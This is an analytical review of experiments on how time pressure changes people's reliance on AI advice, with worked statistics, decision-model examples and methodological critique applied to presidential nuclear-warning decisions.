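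Participants took longer with answer-first advice than with no AI, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 seconds more. With advice-first, they took about as long as with no AI, with a plausible range from 12 seconds less to 6 seconds more. Swaroop and colleagues did not test either difference, because they compared response times only among the three groups that had an AI. They found that participants responded faster with advice-first than with answer-first under the timer (p = 0.02), and that the three groups did not differ significantly without the timer (p = 0.86).

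The aid's benefit was greater accuracy. The timer lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 when people worked alone, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 when they received advice first. If a president's position were similar, an AI decision aid would help most when time was shortest.

The same people also became less critical of the aid under the timer. When the advice came first, over-reliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008). Because 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, people gave the aid's inferior answer in about seven more puzzles per hundred (0.40 × 0.18 ≈ 0.07). The average score fell so little partly because half of the inferior recommendations were for a medicine that still worked, whereas a false nuclear alarm has no partly correct response.

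Some of the increase may be coincidence rather than deference. People in a hurry make more mistakes of their own, and some of those will match the AI's. The second-best medicine was a tempting choice even for someone who ignored the AI. The researchers could have corrected for this by checking how often people without an AI chose the same inferior medicines under the timer, but the paper doesn't report that.

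It's also less certain than it looks that the order of advice changed the timer's effect. Over-reliance rose significantly with advice first, while the smaller rise with answer-first was within the margin of error. Whether the two rises differ from each other is a separate matter:

**(0.59 − 0.41) − (0.44 − 0.36) = 0.10, standard error ≈ 0.085**

A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that, under the timer, participants over-relied on the advice more when they saw it first than when they answered first (p = 0.04).

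### Time to judge and time to revise

In the answer-first arrangement, time pressure can affect the first judgement, the reconsideration or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each separately, in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People were usually more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to revise their answer, as Swaroop and colleagues also note. The effect of the time allowed for the first judgement depended on the task.

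Less time lowered reliance in one study and raised it in the other. The difference could be due to whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own judgement, although neither study tested this. People who are short of time may keep the answer they already have because changing it takes effort. That answer is the machine's if the advice comes first, and their own if they answer before seeing it.

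Suppose that *q* is the chance that someone finishes thinking the matter over before time runs out. Let *d* be the chance that a finished check exposes wrong advice, and *s* the chance that a finished reconsideration comes out in favour of the machine. Then:

**advice-first: share who follow wrong advice = 1 − q × d**

**answer-first: share who switch after a disagreement = q × s**

With invented values of 0.6 for *d* and 0.5 for *s*, a cut in time that lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.4 makes people more deferential in one design, raising the first share from 52% to 76%, and more stubborn in the other, lowering the second share from 40% to 20%.

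A 2022 study by Rastogi and others, which Swaroop and colleagues cite, fits the first half of this account. In that study, people with more time moved further from the AI's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues' remark that participants generally stuck to their first answers fits the second half.

But the account doesn't explain why over-reliance in the answer-first group of the alien experiment did not fall under the timer and may have risen a little. The timer there shortened both phases at once, and people who have rushed their first answer may have little confidence in it. Cao and colleagues also measured how readily people followed the AI's suggestions in general, while the over-reliance rate covers only inferior suggestions. If people with less time to revise mainly failed to follow good advice, their lower reliance was not an improvement. A proper test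 would use one task in both orders and limit the time for each phase separately.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, used the same task to test advice given before and after a person's own inspection. Participants looked for prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each image. They worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance with and without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working alone.

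The second result makes sense if the shorter limit mainly weakened people's first impressions, since late advice can make up for a poor look at the image. The first conflicts with the alien experiment, where showing the advice first also protected accuracy. The difference may be that the alien advice came with a reason people could check quickly. The luggage study also suggests that hurried people don't simply obey, because groups with the highly reliable aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and obeying it would have made them do about as well. The abstract doesn't report effect sizes, and the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so comparing them is less secure than a comparison within one experiment.

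Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work about when an aid should give its advice. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can offset time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, cites Swaroop and colleagues' results to suggest that giving advice first may be better under time pressure, because it is faster and similarly accurate.

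For nuclear warning, the case for answer-first seems stronger, because following a wrong assessment would do far more harm than deciding more slowly. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, Swaroop and colleagues found that the half of participants who relied most on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles under the timer with advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half showed no clear benefit from answering first. But under the timer, the answer-first group took about a third longer per puzzle than the advice-first group, which would be a large increase for a seven-minute decision.

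### Fake hotel reviews and lost bonuses

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three pay rules. Under the basic rule, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under the third, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds, after which the timer counted into negative numbers.

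The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, and people without help get only about 55% of them right, so participants had little basis for judging the AI's verdicts. One group saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw the words that had influenced it, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith measured reliance by how often people corrected a wrong initial answer after right advice, and how often they kept a right initial answer despite wrong advice. Under the time limit, both rates fell in the two groups with explanations, and both drops were significant in the ChatGPT group (p < 0.01). Overall accuracy fell only slightly. In their statistical model, pressure is associated with a drop of about 3% (plausible range 1% to 6%), although this estimate seems to include the effect of the threatened loss as well as the time limit.

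They conclude that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant said they "just went with it" in the timed cases. But the hurried participants also accepted less of the AI's correct advice, which looks more like confusion than deference.

The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both untimed conditions averaged 30 seconds. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly reports that people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when more was at stake, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.44).

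A president facing a warning would have little time and very much at stake. Haduong and Smith tested the threatened loss and the time limit only separately, so their results can't show whether high stakes would slow a hurried person down or only add to the strain.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Most of these participants had no special skill at the task. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people with relevant expertise, including 25 pathologists, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

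Two later papers analyse the same experiment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias, a preference for advice that supports what one already believes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring, the influence of a number one has just seen. The three papers therefore count as one study of time pressure.

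To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far each expert had moved from the first estimate with how far the final estimate still was from the AI's:

**reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)**

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 40% would have a reliance score of 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This is a moderate increase, about half a standard deviation of the differences between the two conditions. In a separate calculation, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

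Both measures use a first estimate from at least two weeks before, and people rarely give the same number twice. If an expert estimated 20% the first time and 30% the second, while ignoring an AI estimate of 60%, the formula would still give a reliance of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. The countdown also raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. Noisier estimates can raise the reliance score and make an earlier estimate look less influential, so some of the increase may not reflect greater trust in the AI.

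Wrong AI advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires. The 7% is a share of all estimates, so it isn't an over-reliance rate. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

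Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made these errors more severe, because the average distance from the truth was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 points without it. They did not test the difference for significance. With 19 cases in each condition, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could be due to chance.

The 2025 paper presents the countdown as weakening confirmation bias, but this is probably the same shift in another form. Among the errors it analyses, the experts moved their estimates about 35% of the way towards the AI's without the countdown and 44% of the way with it.

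This experiment also supports the idea that order matters. The experts were in practice working advice-first, because the AI's estimate was visible from the start of the second round. Each had given an unaided estimate in the first round, as in an answer-first design, but that was two weeks earlier and they may well have forgotten it. Their reliance on the AI rose when time was short, as it did in the alien experiment.

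### Limits that people can overrun

Several of these time limits did not actually stop anyone from deciding late.

| Experiment | Shorter limit | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds | The numbers turned red and went negative |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds | The bonus was lost, but people could still answer |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | People could still answer, though the image had blurred |
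| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 seconds | Time to inspect the X-ray ended |

According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the blurring in the pathology experiment began after three-quarters of the time had passed, so the experts had a clear view for only about 7.5 seconds. The researchers first planned a limit of about seven seconds, based on the time it takes to enter an answer, but lengthened it after people in a pilot test found it too short.

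An enforced limit reduces the available time, whereas an advisory one only adds time pressure, though its effect can be surprisingly large. The advice-first group in the alien experiment took an average of 41 seconds when the suggested time was 60. In the hotel experiment, people averaged about 20 seconds under a 30-second limit and about 30 seconds without one. Some of the untimed answers must have taken longer than 30 seconds, so a few people did need to speed up, but the average fell by far more than the deadline required. Haduong and Smith attribute the poorer decisions to rushing.

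The players in the alien experiment had one sensible reason to finish early: the researchers had asked them to treat as many patients as possible, so time saved on one patient went to the next. This can't explain why the hotel participants hurried, because they had 24 reviews to judge however fast they worked. A president judging a single alarm is in much the same position as the hotel participants, since deciding faster doesn't add more cases.

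The deadline for launching on warning falls between the two kinds of deadline, since missile flight times limit only how long the president has to launch the silo missiles. The hotel experiment comes closest to this situation, because participants who ran late were penalized but could still decide. If presidents reacted as those participants did, they would leave some of the available time unused. Extra minutes from a faster assessment might then help only if they also made the president feel less rushed.

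### Newer tests of the same idea

Researchers have continued to test time pressure with machine advice, though mostly in new tasks. One face-matching study states its main finding in its title, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The earlier research it reviews suggests how much time is enough. In one experiment, people matched faces with about 60% accuracy when they saw them for 0.2 seconds, and with nearly 90% accuracy when they had 2 seconds or no limit. In another, even professional examiners did worse with 2 seconds than with 30. Extra time evidently helps until people have enough for the task, and how much is enough can vary a good deal between two versions of the same task.

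*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, compares AI and human advisers, which most of this research does not do. In its experiment, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and each person worked both with enough time and under time pressure. With enough time, people tended to be averse to the 60% AI. Time pressure weakened this aversion. It did not make people rely more on the 80% AI, but it did make them agree more with the 80% human.

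This result only partly supports the concern that time pressure increases automation bias. Time pressure made people less wary of a poor machine adviser, but the adviser they turned to more was a good human one. Only 74 people were divided between the human and machine advisers, so the difference needs to be tested with a larger sample.

The thesis also suggests how haste might have this effect. Van Rossum used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves towards one answer or the other. Advice mainly shifted the starting point of this total. In an invented example, advice gives the machine's answer a head start of 2 points, and the evidence on the screen counts against it by 1 point per second. After one second the total still favours the machine's answer by 1 point, but after four seconds it is 2 points against it. A person who has to answer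 early therefore still favours the machine's answer, much like a hurried person in an advice-first design.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gave participants five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. Because every group had the same time limit, the study can't test the effect of changing it. The groups differed in how the researchers paid them, so the study shows how incentives work under a fixed time limit.

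*Offloading Score* (2026) has by far the longest limits. Forty people built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. The extra three hours allow for planning, testing and second thoughts, which a limit of a few seconds does not. But the researchers made the comparison to check a new measure of reliance on AI. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, citing Swaroop and colleagues, Haduong and Smith, and Rosbach and colleagues among others, and reasoned that a valid measure should therefore give the one-hour group higher scores. They would have had to treat equal scores as evidence against the measure, rather than against the assumption about time pressure.

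## What recorded response times can show

Researchers can easily record response times in most online experiments because survey software has built-in timers. It is hard to tell what people did during that time, and whether a faster answer means that they thought less.

### What a page timer records

According to *Timing Question*, a help page for the widely used survey platform Qualtrics, researchers can add a hidden timer to any page of a survey. The timer records how many seconds the page was visible before the respondent's first click, last click and submission, and it counts the clicks. If someone returns to a page, the timer adds up the time from each visit, so visits of 20 and 30 seconds are recorded as 50 seconds.

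Two respondents can have identical timing records even if one deliberated much longer than the other. Suppose one page contains a crisis scenario, an AI's assessment and a choice between waiting and launching. One respondent reads for 50 seconds, weighs the assessment for 20, clicks "wait" after 70 seconds and submits the page after 75. Another spends a minute on a text message, skims the page for ten seconds, then clicks and submits at the same times. A last click long after the first may be a change of mind or a stray click on an empty part of the page.

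The device adds a small delay to recorded response times. In *The timing mega-study*, a comparison of software for running experiments, visual reaction times recorded by three online packages varied by less than 9 milliseconds from trial to trial. Sound was less reliable, with lags of more than 100 milliseconds in some browsers. Errors of this size matter for choices that take under a second but hardly matter for a decision that takes a minute, where reading and distraction are much larger sources of error. The averages of 41 and 76 seconds in the alien puzzle experiment, for example, include the time people spent reading the symptoms and rules.

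The best remedy is to put reading, advice and decision on separate pages with separate timers. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) describes a study that did much of this, separately timing people's initial, second and final opinions and their reading of each piece of information.

Timing search and comparison separately can change the conclusion. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), people took longer to choose a target with an X-ray-style display than with a small map. The researchers then subtracted the time participants took to find their first two options, reasoning that nobody can compare options before finding at least two. Among people without AI advice, the difference between the displays disappeared. In a warning crisis, an aid could shorten the search for relevant data without shortening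 the comparison of options, and the total time alone wouldn't show this.

### Slow answers, fast answers and deleted answers

Response times can't fall below zero, but they have no upper limit, so a few very slow answers can distort an average. If five people take 10, 12, 15, 20 and 200 seconds, the mean is 51 seconds, although four of the five took 20 seconds or less. The median is 15 seconds. Researchers often average the logarithms of the times and convert the result back, which here gives about 24 seconds.

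A difference between average log response times converts into a ratio of times. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports such a ratio for an answer-first experiment. People's second decisions took about 0.54 times as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed (95% interval 0.48 to 0.62). Someone who would spend 20 seconds reconsidering after a disagreement would spend about 11 after an agreement. This is a large reduction, but it's not obviously a sign of deference, because a person whose view has just been confirmed has less to reconsider.

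Taking logarithms also reduces the weight of the slowest answers, which may matter most in a crisis. One of the five people above would have missed a three-minute deadline, but neither the median nor the log average shows this. A study meant to inform nuclear warning should also report how many people had decided by each of several deadlines.

Many researchers delete extreme times. The University of St Andrews' guide for researchers, *Using Time in Qualtrics Studies* (2015), notes that a break to watch television can stretch a recorded duration to hours or days. It also suggests that the data may not be meaningful if someone finishes a ten-minute questionnaire in four minutes. Data from such fast responses often aren't meaningful, but speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

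The researchers in the AI-explanation experiment suspected that some very fast participants had clicked without looking, but they found no obvious outliers among the short times. Participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, and the researchers concluded that many participants could solve many of the tasks at a glance. Some participants also failed an attention test hidden in the AI's explanation, but in all of those trials the AI agreed with a first choice that was already correct, so they had little reason to read the explanation.

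Deleting fast answers is especially risky when the study is about time pressure. In the second study in *The Games We Play*, people dividing money made 16.5% of their choices before looking at any information when time was very short, compared with 0.16% when they had more time. The researchers excluded these guesses when they analysed overall generosity, which makes sense if the question is how people weigh information they have seen. But in a study of rushed leaders, a hundredfold rise in choices made without looking at the information would be one of the main results.

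### The same time with different accuracy

A shorter response time could mean that an aid has made the evidence easier to judge, or that people are deciding on less evidence. The drift-diffusion model, which van Rossum used to study advice, shows how both can produce the same average time. In the model, a running total rises with evidence for the right answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one, and the person responds when the total reaches a boundary. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, calls the total's average rate of change the drift and the random variation around it noise.

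Let *v* be the drift, *s* the noise and *z* the distance from the starting point to each of two boundaries, one for each answer. Then:

**mean decision time = (z / v) × tanh(vz / s²)**

**accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vz / s²))**

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With *s* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and *z* = 1, the mean time is 2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.92, in arbitrary units. The table compares this case with two invented aids.

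| Case | Drift (*v*) | Boundary (*z*) | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Aid makes the evidence clearer | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Aid makes people settle for less evidence | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 71% |

A researcher who looked only at response times could not tell the two aids apart. Both cut the average time by about 18%, but the first lowers the error rate from 27% to 12%, while the second raises it to 29%.

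A researcher could easily tell the two aids apart by comparing accuracy, but accuracy would be a poor way to discover that the second aid had made people less careful than they were with no aid. The researcher would need about 8,000 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 71%.

Advice can also move the starting point toward the answer it recommends, which van Rossum found to be its main effect. Suppose that the total starts 0.3 closer to the boundary for the recommended answer, while drift and boundaries stay the same as without an aid. (The formulas above no longer apply, because they assume a start halfway between the boundaries.) When the advice is right, the mean time falls to 0.77 and accuracy rises to 84%. When it is wrong, the error rate rises from 27% to 42%, but the mean time is 0.93, almost exactly the same as with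 no aid, so mean times would barely show a large rise in deference to bad advice.

Psychologists built the model for quick choices, whereas a president can pause, ring an adviser or ask for another report, so these figures only illustrate the problem. But the limit on what response times can show applies more generally. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* explains that if one person is slow and accurate while another is fast and makes more mistakes, analysing speed and accuracy separately can't establish which of them is better at the task.

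Researchers can fit such models to response times and choices together. *A race to belief* (2025) did this for choices between an AI and a human as a source of information. In situations that called for knowledge, the estimated drift rate towards the AI was 1.26, with a boundary of 2.94. In social situations, the estimated drift rate towards the human was 0.70, with a boundary of 3.37. The stronger drift and the lower boundary would both make choices faster in the knowledge situations, and the average time couldn't have shown how much each contributed.

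*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used a related model for clinical advice. Evidence built up faster towards agreeing when the advice was congruent and towards disagreeing when it was incongruent. The rates were the same for AI and human advice. These results count a little against the idea that people process a machine's advice in a special, uncritical way.

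### Whether speed reveals intuition

Economists and psychologists have argued over a similar inference for more than a decade. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster gave more money to a common project, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness comes from reflection. By the same reasoning, someone could conclude that people who quickly accept an AI's assessment must have done so without thinking.

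Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) criticized this reasoning in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. So if an experimenter happens to make one option more attractive, people will tend to choose it faster, whatever kind of thinking they use.

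In one experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1. People chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so many of those choices were easy. The difference in speed disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. Without that adjustment, the times might suggest that selfishness is intuitive, the opposite of the 2012 conclusion.

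They then repeated the common-project game with 175 students and changed how much each group member received for every unit that anyone contributed.

| Return to each member per unit contributed | Share given by the faster half | Share given by the slower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

Students who decided quickly gave less than slower students when the return on giving was low, and more when it was high. At the middle return, the difference was not statistically significant. If speed revealed intuition, the students' intuitions would have had to reverse between the low and high returns.

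In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found that people in experiments on cooperation took longer when they gave a middling amount than when they gave very little or a great deal. Making people feel more conflicted slowed them down, whereas encouraging them to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but no less conflicted. A slow answer may therefore come from someone who feels torn rather than someone who is checking the evidence carefully.

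Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in a commentary called *Fairness is intuitive* after the article they criticise, point out that fast decisions need not be intuitive, even if intuitive decisions are fast. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that even the faster of two groups may have had plenty of time to think. People may also do the same thinking faster. In *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during a risky task and concluded that the brain worked faster under time pressure and did not suppress any particular process.

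In a warning experiment, the researcher decides how alarming the evidence looks. If most of the scenarios look like false alarms, people will tend to decide more quickly when they choose not to launch than when they choose to launch, and an AI that confirms their doubts will speed them up further. This difference in speed is not evidence that restraint is thoughtless. A fairer test would ask people how strongly they lean towards launching or not launching before they see the advice, and then compare response times among people who lean equally strongly.

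Krajbich and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover experiments that put people under time pressure. It therefore doesn't weaken the alien experiment's finding that a countdown made people follow more of the AI's inferior advice, because the researchers assigned the timer at random.

### People who miss the deadline

Random assignment protects a comparison only if researchers analyze all the people they assigned. In two of the 2012 experiments, some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding. About half of those with the 10-second limit answered too late, and the original analysis left them out. Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. They could not confirm that time pressure made people more generous, and they attributed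 the original result to the exclusions.

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) describes a later, much larger test with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. In the time-pressure condition, 65.9% of people did not answer within the time limit, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon.

| Analysis | Extra giving under time pressure, 2012 data | Extra giving under time pressure, 21 laboratories |
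|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who kept to the time rule | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

With everyone included, the effect of time pressure on giving is close to zero (95% interval −2.60 to 1.86 points). The exclusions turn it into an increase of more than 10 points. They remove slow people from the hurried group and hardly anyone from the other, so if slow people tend to give less anyway, the hurried group will look more generous. Krajbich and colleagues' account predicts that slow people will give less in a game where giving is the more popular choice, and in 18 of the 21 laboratories the hurried group gave more than half of its money on average.

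Counting people who ignored the time limit can underestimate its effect, as Bouwmeester and colleagues accept. A defender of the exclusions can argue that these people did not really experience the treatment. But the instructions clearly changed how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried groups averaged between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds and the others between 22 and 34. People in the hurried groups took roughly half as long but gave almost the same amount.

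The same mistake could produce false evidence that haste makes people defer to AI. Suppose that 100 people see wrong advice without a clock, and 100 similar people see it with a countdown. In each group, 40 people answer quickly and 24 of them follow the advice, while 60 check it first and 12 of them follow it. The true rate is 36% in both groups. If 50 of the 60 checkers finish after the countdown and the researcher drops them in proportion to their answers, then:

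**apparent rate under time pressure = (24 + 2) / (40 + 10) = 52%**

The countdown did not itself change any answers, but it seems to have raised over-reliance by 16 points. Any study that enforces a time limit, including Burga's, which allows 1 minute 45 seconds for each early-warning scenario, should therefore report how many people ran out of time and how the analysis counted them. Missing answers may be the most important data, because letting the launch deadline pass in a warning crisis is a choice.

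As one check, *The Games We Play* filled in each missed answer with the same person's choice on the most similar trial under low time pressure, and the main results held. This test is cautious because it assumes that hurrying would not have changed those answers.

It is better to design experiments so that fewer people miss the time limits. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let 935 people practise with the answer slider and told them they would earn nothing more from the task if they broke the time rule. Compliance was high under both time rules, and this time people under time pressure did give more. This doesn't settle the dispute about cooperation, but their design avoids the choice between keeping people who broke the rule, which dilutes the comparison, and excluding them, which biases it.

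### Measures of checking and strain

The best way to find out whether people deliberated is to record what they did. The most basic measure is whether they looked at the evidence behind the AI's advice. In an analysis in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they said they had not. When they said they had not used it, they most often relied on the AI's explanation.

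*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence.

People who already doubt the advice are more likely to check it, so these comparisons don't prove that checking makes people more critical. The comparisons also rely partly on what people say they did, and the agreement rates of 50% and 64% count agreement with both correct and incorrect advice.

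Software can log some checks directly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) let people consult any source to verify a chatbot's answers, and recorded the number of visits and whether each source was an AI tool. Someone who checks a chatbot against another chatbot may spend as long as someone who reads an original document, but the check is probably less independent. The rule that a missile threat must appear in two sensor systems based on different physics similarly requires independent checks.

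Eye tracking shows where people look, but not how they interpret what they see. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, published in May 2026, people interpreting chest X-rays with an AI's help looked at the original image for longer when the AI was wrong than when it was right. When it was wrong, they looked at the image for an average of 4.26 seconds without an explanation, and adding one that they could check against the image raised this to 5.12 seconds.

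A randomised trial with pharmacists, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), had similar results. Pharmacists looked at an image of the filled prescription for a median of 0.80 seconds both without help and with an AI that didn't indicate its certainty. The median was 0.92 seconds when the AI showed how uncertain it was.

An aid can also speed up one part of a task while lengthening the whole. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study from January 2026, tested software that draws boxes around possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Radiologists found the abnormality sooner with the boxes but looked at it for longer, and their total reading time increased. If a warning system had the same effect on a president, more inspection would follow an earlier alert, and the time saved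 in assessment would be a poor measure of the total time used.

Spending more time on a case does not guarantee a better decision. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people annotating clinical notes spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong, but were still less accurate on those cases than on the ones where it was right.

Requests for delay are the measure closest to the choice a president would face. A simulated warning task could record them by letting people order a second sensor reading. A slow response might reflect careful thought or inattention, but someone who accepts a penalty to get more time has evidently judged that they need it.

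Researchers also need to measure how rushed people felt, which they can't infer from the time limit alone. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that physical signs of stress may predict poor decisions more reliably than a calculation based on time. Monitoring heart rate, or asking people after each decision to rate how rushed they felt, might have helped explain why people judging hotel reviews used only about 20 of their 30 seconds.
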